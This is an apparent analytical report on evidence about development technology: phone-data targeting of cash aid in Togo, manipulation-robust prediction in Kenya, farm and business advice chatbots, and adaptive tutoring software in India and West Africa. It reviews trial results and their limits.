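With fresh data and a fresh formula, a program for the poorest 30 percent missed an average of 37.1 percent of them. If nobody updated either, the error grew by about 1.7 percentage points a year, which would bring it to roughly 47 percent after six years. Old household data added about three times as much error as an old formula. Revisiting every household to update the data costs about $31 million in the median country, while a sample survey for refitting the formula costs about $1.3 million. Weighing these costs against the money that would otherwise go to the wrong people, the researchers recommend that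 most programs update both every one to three years.

This makes phone data look better than they do in the table, because phone companies collect new records every day. If its error rose by 1.7 points a year, a proxy means test that started with Togo's 37 percent error would take between seven and eight years to become as inaccurate as a fresh phone model, and some governments wait that long between updates. The comparison is only suggestive, since the 1.7-point figure comes from other countries. A phone model also needs regular refitting, and the link between phone use and poverty may change faster than the link between a household's roof and its consumption.

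Asking villagers who is poor may produce a list that stays accurate for longer. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes a study in Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test was more accurate than the community's choices at first but less accurate after one year. Both became less accurate, but the villagers had given more weight to characteristics that predicted future poverty.

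Moving a model to another country is harder still. *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data* (Blumenstock, 2018) found that a method developed in Rwanda also worked in Afghanistan when fitted to Afghan data, but a model fitted in one country could not estimate wealth in the other. The method therefore needs a new survey in each country, much as the cervical screening model needed new photographs for each phone.

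### When people respond to the rule

Even an up-to-date model can lose accuracy if people change their behavior to get a better result. Novissi's rural phase was probably safe from this at first, because the scores came from phone use before registration opened. A program that used the same method every year would give people a reason to change how they use their phones so that they appear poor.

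Lenders already face this problem. In Kenya, many apps set loan amounts based on how applicants use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) recounts a press report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and then took $30,000 in one day. People also adapt to household surveys. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), cites an experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey.

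Suppose that a program pays a person b for each unit of some behavior x, such as making calls. Left alone, the person would choose x₀. Changing costs effort or money, and the cost rises with the square of the change:

payoff = b × x − c × (x − x₀)² / 2

One more unit always earns b, while its cost grows as the person moves further from x₀ and equals c × (x − x₀). The person stops where the two are equal:

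x = x₀ + b/c

If b is 2 and c is 4, the person increases x by 0.5. If c is only 1, the increase is 2.

Such changes would do little harm to accuracy if everyone had the same c, because the program could subtract the same amount from everybody. But some people find it easier to change than others. For example, when b is 2, a person with a natural level of 3 and a c of 1 moves to 5, while a person with a natural level of 4 and a c of 4 moves to 4.5, which reverses their order.

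An ordinary regression ignores this. If y is the payment that the program would make if it knew the person's true situation, the regression chooses a constant a and a rate b that minimize the average of

(y − a − b × x₀)²

Björkegren and colleagues replace natural behavior with the behavior they expect once the rule is in force:

(y − a − b × (x₀ + b/c))²

Since b now appears inside the predicted behavior, the estimator accounts for the extra manipulation that a higher reward causes. It tends to put less weight on behaviors that are easy to change, because people differ most in how much they change them. This makes the rule slightly less accurate on the original data but more accurate in use.

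The researchers designed one simulation to show how bad the problem can get. In it, an ordinary regression's average squared error rose from 0.25 to about 4,200 once people changed their behavior in response. The adjusted rule had an error of about 7 both before and after. The usual remedy, refitting the ordinary rule to people's new behavior, did not help because the program alternated between two bad rules.

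### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 aspects of phone use, though not the content of calls or messages. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app offered weekly cash rewards instead.

In some weeks, the reward did not depend on phone use, so the researchers could observe people's normal behavior. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This let the researchers estimate how hard each behavior was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and the tenth of people who found it easiest to manipulate their behavior found it at least twice as easy as the tenth who found it hardest.

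In the final stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them an ordinary rule or an adjusted one, and either kept the rule secret or explained it. The 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues gives an example of an explained rule: 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

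The ordinary income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With c for texts at 0.035, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week, according to the formula. The adjusted rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, which should lead to only about 3 fewer texts a week. It kept most of the reward for making calls, which are harder to manipulate.

The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical gap between what a person received and what their true characteristic called for. Averaged over all the characteristics, the results were:

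| Rule | Error when secret | Error when explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Explaining the ordinary rule made it 23 percent less accurate. A program that explained the adjusted rule would be only about 9 percent less accurate than one that kept the ordinary rule secret. The difference between the two explained rules was statistically significant across all characteristics, but not for income alone.

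The experiment gives good evidence that people manipulate simple rules and that a program can partly prepare for this. It is less informative about programs that give cash to the poor, because phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in participants' incomes, each rule used at most three behaviors, and participants earned more by appearing richer. People trying to appear poor might switch to another SIM card or use their phones less, which could make them lose work or contact with relatives.

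An agency may be able to get some warning without a full experiment. The researchers asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule based on the predictions did much better than the ordinary rule for one of two characteristics and about the same for the other.

### Arguments over phone-based selection

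The best argument for using phone data in Togo was speed. The government needed to choose recipients within months, during a pandemic, and the phone survey took two weeks. Visiting every household would have been slow and risky, and the median cost of doing so is nearly eight times the $4 million budget of Novissi's rural phase. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) notes that phone records have also helped direct humanitarian aid in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The case for phone data is much weaker where a government has time and a recent registry.

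One objection is that applicants cannot understand a score built from hundreds of features. The Kenyan experiment partly answers this, because it showed that a program can publish its rule without losing much accuracy, but its rules were short enough to fit on a phone screen. Simpler uses of the phone records were tested in Togo. Selecting the people who spent the least on calls and texts missed 68 percent of the poorest, only slightly fewer than a lottery would have. Using the records only to infer where people lived, then selecting by area, was also substantially less accurate than the full model. A published rule that combined a few features might do better.

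Novissi paid through mobile money, so people without phones could not have received the cash under any method of selection. Their exclusion was therefore not the model's fault, though the program could have added another way to apply and be paid. Phone data can also supplement a survey instead of replacing it. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) found that in Afghanistan the two together identified the poorest households more accurately than either alone. The review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reports that the phone model there had an AUC of 0.68 on its own, compared with 0.73 for household assets.

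Appeals are a harder problem. A family rejected by a proxy means test can point out that it no longer owns a motorcycle, but a person can hardly argue that their calling pattern is a poorer person's. A program could interview anyone who appeals. Novissi's rural phase had 154,238 registrants and money for 29 percent, so it had to reject about 110,000. If a tenth of them appealed and each household visit cost $12, the top of the range that *Moving targets* gives for large surveys, the visits would cost about $130,000, or 3 percent of the budget. Visiting scattered households would cost more, though interviewers could do some of the work by phone.

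An interview would still leave many cases in doubt. A proxy means test that Aiken and colleagues fitted specifically to rural Togo explained only 17 percent of the variation in consumption. Neighbors may know about an illness or a failed harvest that a short questionnaire or phone record would miss, so a village committee might judge appeals better, if it did not favor its members' friends.

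## Advice chatbots for farmers and small businesses

An advice chatbot is useful only if people ask it questions, understand the answers and act on them sensibly, whereas Togo's poverty model required nothing of the people it scored beyond ordinary phone use. FarmerChat, a chatbot for small farmers, has more than a million users, but no trial has yet shown whether it raises their harvests or incomes. In a completed trial, a chatbot for Kenyan entrepreneurs made no detectable difference to revenues and profits on average, but weaker businesses lost money and stronger ones probably gained.

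FarmerChat comes from Digital Green, a non-profit that has worked on farm advice since 2008. It answers questions about crops, livestock, pests and weather, which farmers can ask by text, voice or photo. In February 2026, Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) reported that FarmerChat had more than 1 million users across India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Brazil. Many have nobody else to ask, since India has fewer than one extension agent (an adviser who works with farmers) per 750 farmers, and Kenya has fewer than one per 1,000.

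### A spoken question, step by step

FarmerChat was one of five projects in the AIEP Initiative, which the Gates Foundation funded and the German development agency GIZ ran in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), a report on technical lessons from the initiative, describes how a system answers a question from a bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya. The rains are late, so she calls a phone line and asks in Swahili when to plant. One model turns her speech into text, and another translates the text into English. The system identifies the topics as beans and weather, fetches a forecast, and searches a library of farming manuals for planting advice. A language model writes an answer from the results. The system then translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after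 she stops speaking.

Developers usually test speech recognition by comparing the transcript with what the person really said:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

Word error rate treats all words alike, but a farmer's question often depends on a single word. Hindi speakers may use the English word "mushroom" and pronounce it "mushraum." One AIEP system transcribed this as a similar-sounding Hindi word, which the translation model rendered as "mosquitoes," and the search returned nothing relevant. In a ten-word question, that one transcription mistake gives an error rate of only 10 percent. The measure can also overstate errors. Many African and Indian languages have several accepted spellings for the same word, and a test that allows only one will count the others as mistakes.

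Translation models have similar problems with farm vocabulary. The Hindi word for paddy rice can be spelled "dhaan" or "dhan," and two of the best models, from Google and India's Bhashini program, translate some spellings as "money."

Developers need to test speech recognition and translation together, as work on Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, shows. Digital Green and two partners recorded 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers, validated 76 hours of it, and trained what was then the best Gikuyu speech model available. The results were much worse when they passed its transcripts to a translation model. A probable cause is the small marks that Gikuyu writers place over the letters i and u. Speech models wrote these marks in different ways. Gikuyu speakers can cope with the variation, but the translation models produced substantially different English depending on which mark they received.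 Collis and colleagues describe offering a service in English, Swahili and Hindi as fairly straightforward, but performance in Gikuyu and in Bhojpuri, which is spoken in Bihar, was often too poor to offer one. Newer commercial models had improved in some such languages by early 2026, but not in all.

The next step, finding the right information, depends on the library as well as the model. Most good farming manuals are in English, and specialists have to check each one for advice that is out of date or wrong for the region. Digital Green measures recall, the share of correct responses that the system retrieves. CGD's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reports that fine-tuning (further training on examples from the task) raised recall on one crop-advice benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5, though recall improved much less for some crops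 than for others.

A test of the written answers had better results. Agronomists in Kenya and India prepared 114 questions in English, partly from 28,896 that farmers had asked the AIEP systems, and rated several models' answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, practicality and clarity. All the models scored very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them. These scores don't necessarily contradict the low recall, since an answer can be clear and accurate but omit an important fact. The agronomists also found it hard to write questions with a single right answer. For example, the best fertilizer dose depends on what grew in the field last year, what the farmer has already applied and what the local shop sells.

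Even small error rates add up over these steps. Suppose the transcript keeps the meaning of 90 percent of questions, the translation keeps it for 90 percent of those, the search finds the right document for 90 percent of the rest, and the model then answers 95 percent correctly:

0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.69

About 69 percent of farmers would get a correct answer, not counting errors in translating the answer back. The chatbot would score 95 percent on a benchmark that supplied a typed English question and the right document.

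Evaluations need to test speed separately. None of the AIEP projects could consistently answer a spoken question in under five seconds. One cut its average delay by a factor of 25, from around four minutes to just under ten seconds, by hosting the models inside the country and sending smaller audio files.

Advice helps only if farmers can understand it and act on it. The research company 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 users of the AIEP services, and 33 percent said some of the information was hard to understand. Users with less schooling reported this more often. Half of the farmers who had not applied the advice said they could not get or afford what it called for.

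### Watching and counting users

The International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) is testing FarmerChat with farmers and extension agents in India and Kenya. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes how researchers watch people use it in the field, note what they ask and where they get stuck, and check whether the answers suit local supplies, prices and labor. IFPRI has not yet published the official results, but the early impressions are that farmers respond best to specific local advice and trust it more when it agrees with their own experience. Women seem to benefit from simpler sign-up and an introduction from other users, and voice seems to matter most to farmers with little education.

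Larger numbers come from Digital Green's usage data. The organization released a rebuilt version of the app in mid-2026, and its *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026) compares the old and new versions.

| Country | People opening the app who ask a question (old → new) | Questions per active farmer (old → new) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 36.6% → 58.9% | 1.3 → 2.6 |
| Kenya | 37.7% → 55.8% | 1.4 → 2.2 |
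| Ethiopia | 45.1% → 60.2% | 1.8 → 3.5 |
| Nigeria | 44.8% → 57.4% | 1.4 → 2.1 |

The increases are large and consistent, though some of the difference could come from the season or from changes in who was joining. The table also shows how little a count of users means, since at least two in five people who open the new version never ask anything. Among the most active Kenyan users, 14.8 percent were still using it in the tenth week, up from 8.7 percent. (The accompanying text gives "more than one in five," which does not match.)

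Digital Green writes that FarmerChat reaches more than 1.7 million farmers in six countries and that around 70 percent of them act on its advice. The 70 percent figure is impossible if "reaches" includes everyone who opens the app, because fewer than 61 percent of those people ask a question in each of the four countries.

Shared phones make the counts even harder to interpret. If a couple share a phone, they may appear in the data as one user who asks about both goats and maize, and advice based on one partner's earlier questions could be wrong for the other. Users also pass advice on to people who never open the app, so the counts can understate its reach.

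### The survey of 450 Kenyan users

60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), a phone survey of 450 Kenyans, reports the same 70 percent figure, here as the share who said they had applied FarmerChat's advice in the previous 30 days. 60 Decibels drew respondents at random from a Digital Green database of people who had used the app at least once since January 2025, so the survey leaves out everyone who never tried it, which in Kenya is most farmers.

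The people who had tried it were unusual. Fifty-one percent had a university degree or similar qualification, and 72 percent were men. This probably explains why 80 percent counted typed search among the most useful features and only 19 percent chose voice. Digital Green reports that when its staff sat with farmers, the farmers used voice first. A survey of current users can make voice look unimportant if the people who need it most gave up on the chatbot or never tried it.

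60 Decibels improved on the usual question of whether advice was useful. Interviewers who did not know how the app had answered reminded farmers of their recent questions and asked what they had done as a result. Analysts then compared the farmers' accounts with the app's answers. Sixty-six percent of farmers said they had done something, and 49 percent described something that at least partly matched the advice. Only about 24 percent of all respondents described actions that matched it completely.

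These are still farmers' own reports, and some would have planted the same seed or called the same vet without the app. Seventy-eight percent said FarmerChat had given them a much better season, but nobody measured their harvests or compared them with similar farmers' harvests.

### Text messages as a yardstick

Trials of text messaging, a much simpler technology than chatbots, suggest what size of effect to expect. In AgriFocus Africa's *Harnessing the benefits of digital agriculture for smallholder farmers in East Africa*, the economists Raissa Fabregas and Michael Kremer summarize six experiments that sent farming advice by text to more than 128,000 farmers in Kenya and Rwanda. The messages mostly encouraged maize growers to try inputs such as lime, which makes soil less acidic.

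The text messages multiplied the odds of following the advice by 1.22, a gain of about two percentage points. If 11 farmers in 100 would have followed the advice anyway, about 13 would follow it after receiving the texts. Because a text costs almost nothing, the researchers estimate that benefits could be about 46 times the costs at large scale. Repeating the messages helped slightly, but telling farmers that the advice was specific to their local soil did not, and neither did a follow-up phone call in the one project that tried it.

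The two-point gain is an intention-to-treat effect, so it can't be compared with the 70 percent of FarmerChat users who said they had applied its advice. Where possible, the text-message trials used purchase records, which differed significantly from what farmers said in surveys. Farmers may have bought some inputs elsewhere, but there were also signs of misreporting.

A chatbot should be able to do more than a text message, since it can answer a farmer's own question. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a phone-based service with 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha. Based on the farmers' survey answers, the trial found that the service improved their knowledge, increased their use of recommended practices and modestly raised yields.

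### The FarmerChat trials

The main test of FarmerChat is a randomized trial in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) sets out the plan for the trial, which covers about 3,000 farmers. In 300 villages, staff help farmers install the app and advise them on how to ask questions. In half of these villages and half of the other 300, farmers watch a video meant to raise their aspirations. The main outcomes include farmers' knowledge and practices, while harvests and income are secondary. The trial runs until March 2027.

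Unlike the survey, this trial will count farmers who install the app and then ignore it. However, it may be too small to detect an effect like that of the text messages. Suppose that about 12 percent of farmers adopt some practice, and that 1,500 farmers have the app and 1,500 do not. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

√[0.12 × 0.88 × (1/1,500 + 1/1,500)] = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points

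Researchers normally want a difference of about two standard errors, here 2.3 points, before they rule out chance. If the true gain were two points, the trial would fail to detect it more often than not. Farmers in the same village tend to behave alike, which makes a gain even harder to detect, though combining several practices into one score or using data from before the trial would help. A result of "no significant effect" in 2027 would therefore not show that FarmerChat has less effect than a text message.

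The result will also be harder to interpret because Digital Green replaced the app in the middle of the trial, so farmers probably used two quite different versions. And it may not apply to most farmers, who will never have a researcher install an app for them. An April 2026 update in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record plans for their trials, partly addresses this second problem. In 100 of the villages with the app, Digital Green will hold its usual group sessions to sign up more farmers. In another 100, users will meet to share their experiences and give feedback.

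A second trial, in 317 Ethiopian villages, works through extension agents and is closer to ordinary conditions. One group of agents learns to use FarmerChat, another also encourages farmers to use it, and a third gets nothing. The trial runs to January 2028. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), the trial can reliably detect a change of 0.17 SD in fertilizer use, which the researchers equate with 3.5 percentage points. But for a yes-or-no outcome that starts at 45 percent, 0.17 SD is normally more than 8 points. Even 3.5 points is more than the average effect of the text messages. Farm revenue would have to rise by about 21 percent for the trial to be likely to detect the change.

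### A business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

The completed trial tested business advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports on 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including farms, food stalls, clothes shops and internet cafés, who were recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

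The researchers gave 322 of the entrepreneurs a WhatsApp adviser that used GPT-4, then a new model from OpenAI. They had instructed it to tailor its advice to small Kenyan firms, for example by suggesting a *chama* (an informal savings group) rather than venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received a business training guide, though earlier studies had found that people rarely use such material. Giving both groups some form of help made it less likely that any difference came merely from the feeling of being helped. Everyone answered three surveys before the trial and up to four afterwards, and the researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into a single score.

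Eighty-five percent of those offered the adviser used it, and the whole group, including those who never used it, sent an average of 17 messages and received nearly 24 suggestions. Yet the average effect on business performance was between −0.01 and 0.05 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers treated extreme values, and neither figure differed significantly from zero.

The researchers had planned in advance to look separately at businesses above and below the median before the trial. In the weaker half, the adviser lowered performance by 0.09 SD. In the stronger half, it raised performance by 0.19 SD. Since the groups are equal in size, the average effect is:

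½ × (−0.09) + ½ × 0.19 = 0.05 SD

The adviser left the weaker businesses about 8 percent worse off in revenue and profit, while the stronger ones did about 15 percent better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent and a gain of over 15 percent. An evaluator who saw only the 0.05 would conclude that the adviser was harmless and perhaps slightly useful.

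The evidence that weaker businesses were harmed is firmer than the evidence that stronger ones benefited. In the 2024 version, the plausible range for the effect on the weaker half is −0.15 to −0.03 SD, while the range for the stronger half is −0.02 to 0.38 SD, which includes zero. The difference between the halves is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers tested only three such splits, including gender and earlier use of ChatGPT, and the difference between strong and weak businesses stayed significant after they corrected for the number of splits.

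It is less clear how much the comparison group was already using AI. In the appendix to their published paper, Otis and colleagues report that 38 percent of that group used ChatGPT at least weekly before the trial. But *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, their article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states that 80 percent of participants had never used a generative AI tool. If the appendix is right, the trial measured the effect of adding a specially prepared AI adviser when many people could already use a general one.

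### The same advice, put to different use

Otis and colleagues found no sign that owners of stronger businesses asked better questions. Owners of strong and weak businesses sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. A program trained to tell from the messages whether an owner's business was strong or weak was right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing. It did no better with the chatbot's answers.

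The difference appeared in the changes owners made next, which they described in surveys. Among weaker businesses without the adviser, 39 percent of these descriptions mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised that share by about 12 percentage points. A price cut that brings in few new customers reduces revenue. Owners of stronger businesses were more likely to describe changes specific to their business, often crediting the AI. One rented out gaming accessories in his internet café, and another found a different source of power for blackouts.

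Otis and colleagues conclude that stronger owners were better at picking suggestions that suited them. This fits the evidence, but they inferred it from the text after seeing the results, and the trial did not test it directly. Stronger businesses may also have had more cash or customers, so that the same idea paid off better for them. The article for managers overstates the evidence when it calls judgment the key factor.

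The result supports Toyama's view of technology as an amplifier and is better evidence than most because the researchers measured business performance before the trial. Earlier experiments with narrower tasks, such as writing or customer support, mostly found that AI helped weaker workers more. People could often use the AI's output unchanged in those tasks, while these owners had to choose among two dozen suggestions of mixed quality.

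Rating the chatbot's answers before launch would not have revealed the problem, because both groups got similar answers. A better test would have been to show typical suggestions to a few dozen owners of weak and strong businesses, ask which they would try first, and have experienced local traders judge the choices. Farm advice needs the same check, because a farmer who spends scarce cash on an unsuitable fertilizer is worse off than one who never asked, and an average across all farmers could hide this.

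### Possible remedies and later trials

David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that the adviser costs only a few dollars per person and that human coaches could help owners use it well. The chatbot could also learn more about a business before it recommends anything. FarmerChat's new version already asks a clarifying question or two before it answers. Neither remedy has yet been tested in a trial like the one in Kenya. Models newer than GPT-4 may give fewer generic suggestions, but an owner still has to decide which suggestions to follow.

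Some owners avoid the problem by using AI for smaller tasks. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes people who use it to write first drafts, which they then adapt. One, the host of a weekly radio segment for entrepreneurs, asks ChatGPT for topics and then looks for real examples from the Hausa-speaking community. This works because he knows his listeners. The weaker Kenyan owners may have lacked that kind of knowledge about their customers.

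*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor with 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala, due to end in December 2027. The Kenyan result will be hard to check with this trial. With one follow-up survey, the standard error of the gap between strong and weak businesses would be about 0.22 SD, roughly as large as the gap itself in Kenya. The plan includes several surveys, which should reduce the standard error.

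A larger trial in Tanzania covers people who may not have a smartphone. Callers dial a free number and ask a voice assistant called AVA questions in Swahili. The researchers randomly assigned 3,000 business owners and would-be entrepreneurs to AVA, recorded lessons about credit, both, or neither. The AEA RCT Registry's *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) lists borrowing, financial knowledge and business confidence as the main outcomes, with income as a secondary one. The researchers already know that, in the group offered both services, AVA's position in the phone menu sharply reduced the number of people who reached it, so they will judge the assistant mainly by the group offered AVA alone.

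## Tutoring software in India and West Africa

Farmers and shop owners decide for themselves whether to consult a chatbot, but a school can schedule tutoring software and have an adult make sure pupils use it. The programs with the largest gains, in India, Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, all set aside fixed sessions for the software. In two American studies published in 2026, pupils mostly ignored the AI tutor they were given, and the gains were small or absent.

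### An after-school trial in Delhi

Mindspark, made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives, gives pupils exercises in mathematics and language that match what they already know. A diagnostic test sets each pupil's starting level, and the program adjusts the exercises as the pupil progresses. Teachers in Indian schools usually follow the textbook for the grade, although many pupils are years behind it. In the Rajasthan schools that later adopted Mindspark, the average eighth grader did mathematics at a fourth-grade level, and individual pupils ranged from second- to eighth-grade level.

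Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian ran the first trial in Delhi, offering 314 pupils access to Mindspark at after-school centers. After four and a half months, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi, among the largest measured for any education program.

Two of the three researchers, Muralidharan and Singh (2025), later explained in *Adapting for scale* why they doubted that the results would hold at a larger scale. The trial was small, and its pupils were not typical because they had asked to join. The centers existed only to deliver Mindspark, which kept the quality of the sessions high. The sessions took place outside school hours, so pupils missed no lessons. The program also cost about $180 per pupil a year, which few governments could have afforded.

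### The move into government schools

For a second trial, the researchers, Educational Initiatives and the state government of Rajasthan redesigned almost everything except the software. They worked in 80 government schools that had room for a computer lab, and randomly chose 40 to get one. Every class from first to eighth grade went to the lab for six periods a week, three for mathematics and three for Hindi. In the two subjects, these periods replaced about a quarter of ordinary lessons in primary grades and 40 to 50 percent in middle grades.

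The laptops had extra batteries because of power cuts. There were too few laptops for everyone, so pupils often worked in pairs, each with their own headphones. The class teacher was supposed to come along, answer questions and keep order. A locally hired assistant, paid about $150 a month, looked after the machines and helped pupils log in, but did no teaching.

After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools scored 0.22 SD higher in mathematics and 0.20 SD higher in Hindi. The test questions came from outside the software and covered a wide range of levels, so the result does not merely reflect practice on familiar questions. After the first four or five months, the gains were 0.15 and 0.11 SD, about half of what the Delhi pupils achieved in that time. But the program cost roughly $40 per pupil a year, less than a quarter of the cost in Delhi.

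Part of the gain could have come from extra teaching time, because schools cut other subjects to partly make up for the lost lessons. In middle grades, total time for mathematics and Hindi rose by about 25 percent. Muralidharan and Singh found nearly identical effects when they looked only at grades where the total was the same as in the matched comparison school.

On official school examinations, however, neither fifth nor eighth graders did significantly better. This may be because pupils were learning material they were already expected to know. The software's records show that more than 97 percent of the mathematics questions it gave eighth graders in the second year were below grade level. A ministry that judged Mindspark by its own examinations would have concluded that the software did nothing, and a parent whose child needed to pass one might reasonably agree.

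It is less certain that matching exercises to each pupil's level made the difference. *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) tested this feature alone with 1,528 pupils in 15 Indian public schools. All used adaptive software, but one group got only exercises for its own grade. After nine months, the pupils with exercises at their own level did no better on average, though those who started out weak scored 0.22 SD higher. In Rajasthan, by contrast, weak and strong pupils gained about equally, which suggests that regular practice and quick feedback also helped.

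Software has often failed when it replaced ordinary teaching. Muralidharan and Singh cite an earlier Indian program that lowered scores and a large program in Brazil that had no significant effect. In Pakistan, Beg, Lucas and colleagues found that electronic lessons helped when they involved the existing teachers, while similar content on pupils' own tablets lowered scores by 0.4 standard deviations.

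### What happened when support staff were cut

The lab assistants were the largest recurring expense in Rajasthan. In July 2019, at the start of the third year, the program began sharing each assistant among three or four schools, and monthly use fell by about half. Educational Initiatives saw the drop in the software's records and worked with the schools to reverse it. By November use had recovered, although the program had not restored the earlier staffing.

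| | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants | one per school | one per 3–4 schools |
| Hours per pupil, mathematics | 31.6 | 29.3 |
| Hours per pupil, Hindi | 27.1 | 21.8 |
| Gain during the year, mathematics | 0.14 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Gain during the year, Hindi | 0.12 SD | 0.07 SD |

J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India*, mentions the fall and recovery in use but not the smaller gains. The estimates of yearly gains are less reliable than the main result because they assume that last year's test score captures all of the program's earlier effects. The fall in gains from the second year to the third could also be due to chance.

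Muralidharan and Singh attribute the decline to lost practice time, since an hour on Mindspark was associated with about as much learning in the third year as in the second. In mathematics, ten hours of use was associated with a gain of about 0.07 SD in both years. At that rate, losing 2.3 hours should reduce a pupil's gain by about 0.016 SD, less than half of the 0.04 SD decline. In Hindi, by contrast, the 5.3 lost hours account for most of the decline. The estimates are imprecise, so the mismatch in mathematics may be noise, but it could also mean that pupils worked less well without an adult nearby. Teachers were in the lab in only about half of observations.

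The figure of 0.07 SD per ten hours also overstates what Mindspark adds to a school. At that rate, the 31.6 hours of the second year would have produced a gain of 0.22 SD, but the measured gain was 0.14 SD. The figure comes from comparing pupils in the same class, who had all missed the same ordinary lessons, so it does not subtract what they would have learned in those lessons. More diligent pupils may also have logged more hours, which would inflate the figure.

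A trial in 83 residential government schools in Uttar Pradesh tested the role of support staff. All the schools had Khan Academy, a free American library of online lessons and exercises. Randomly chosen schools also got an assistant whose only job was to make the sessions happen by keeping the connection working, protecting the weekly practice time and supervising the pupils. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation in 31 weeks. The assistants also helped teachers choose content, so the extra practice time may not explain the whole gain. Both groups had the same software, so access to it cannot explain any of the difference.

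### The program in Andhra Pradesh

In Delhi and Rajasthan, researchers helped design the programs they tested, but the government of Andhra Pradesh had already started its own. In 2019, it gave 30 tablets with adaptive mathematics software to each of 520 schools, for pupils in grades six to nine. *Scaling the personalized adaptive learning program in Andhra Pradesh, India* (Cupito, 2025) reports that teachers were told to use the tablets in two of their eight weekly mathematics periods, and that field staff helped run the labs.

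A team led by the economist Michael Kremer evaluated the program, but press accounts of the trial differ. EducationWorld reports that it covered 14,000 pupils in 120 schools, and that pupils with the software gained about 2.3 times as much as the others. Vision IAS's *Personalised Adaptive Learning in A.P. led to better math learning outcomes* (2025) gives the number of schools as 60. The team's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, updated in March 2026, lists 60 schools with the program and 60 without, which explains the difference. The entry does not give the final effect on test scores.

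A ratio such as 2.3 does not show how large that effect is. If the comparison pupils gained 0.10 SD, it means an extra 0.13 SD, but if they gained 0.30 SD, it means an extra 0.39 SD. The registry entry gives only one test-score comparison between the two groups, from an early check in six schools, where pupils with the software scored 0.3 SD higher. With so few schools, a gap that large could easily have arisen by chance.

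According to the entry, the team chose the 60 program schools from more than 500 that took part, and a school's chance of selection depended on how much it had used the software. If heavy users were more likely to be chosen, those 60 would have been better run than average. Pupils also took the final test on tablets, which could have favored those who had practiced on them. The team later compared tablet and paper tests to see how much this mattered.

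A second experiment compared two versions of the software. When pupils got stuck, one version went back as many as three or four grades to find what they had missed, and the other went back only one. Pupils using the first version scored about 0.2 SD higher, but the scores came from the software's own tests, which may reward familiarity with its exercises.

### Conversational tutors in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone

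Mindspark chooses among exercises that people have already written, while conversational tutors can also respond to a pupil's own words. Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, was one of the first conversational tutors to go through a trial in Africa. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that in a trial across eleven Ghanaian schools, pupils who used Rori improved in mathematics by about 0.36 SD more than other pupils. They had two sessions a week at school, so they did not have to find the time or motivation on their own. With only eleven schools, a few unusually good or bad ones could affect the result.

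*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial of Microsoft's Copilot, a general chatbot, as an English tutor in Edo State, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils used Copilot after school for six weeks, with teachers guiding the sessions. On the final test, pupils in the program scored 0.31 SD higher than those outside it. But the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils in the program had more chance to learn. In English alone, the effect was 0.23 SD.

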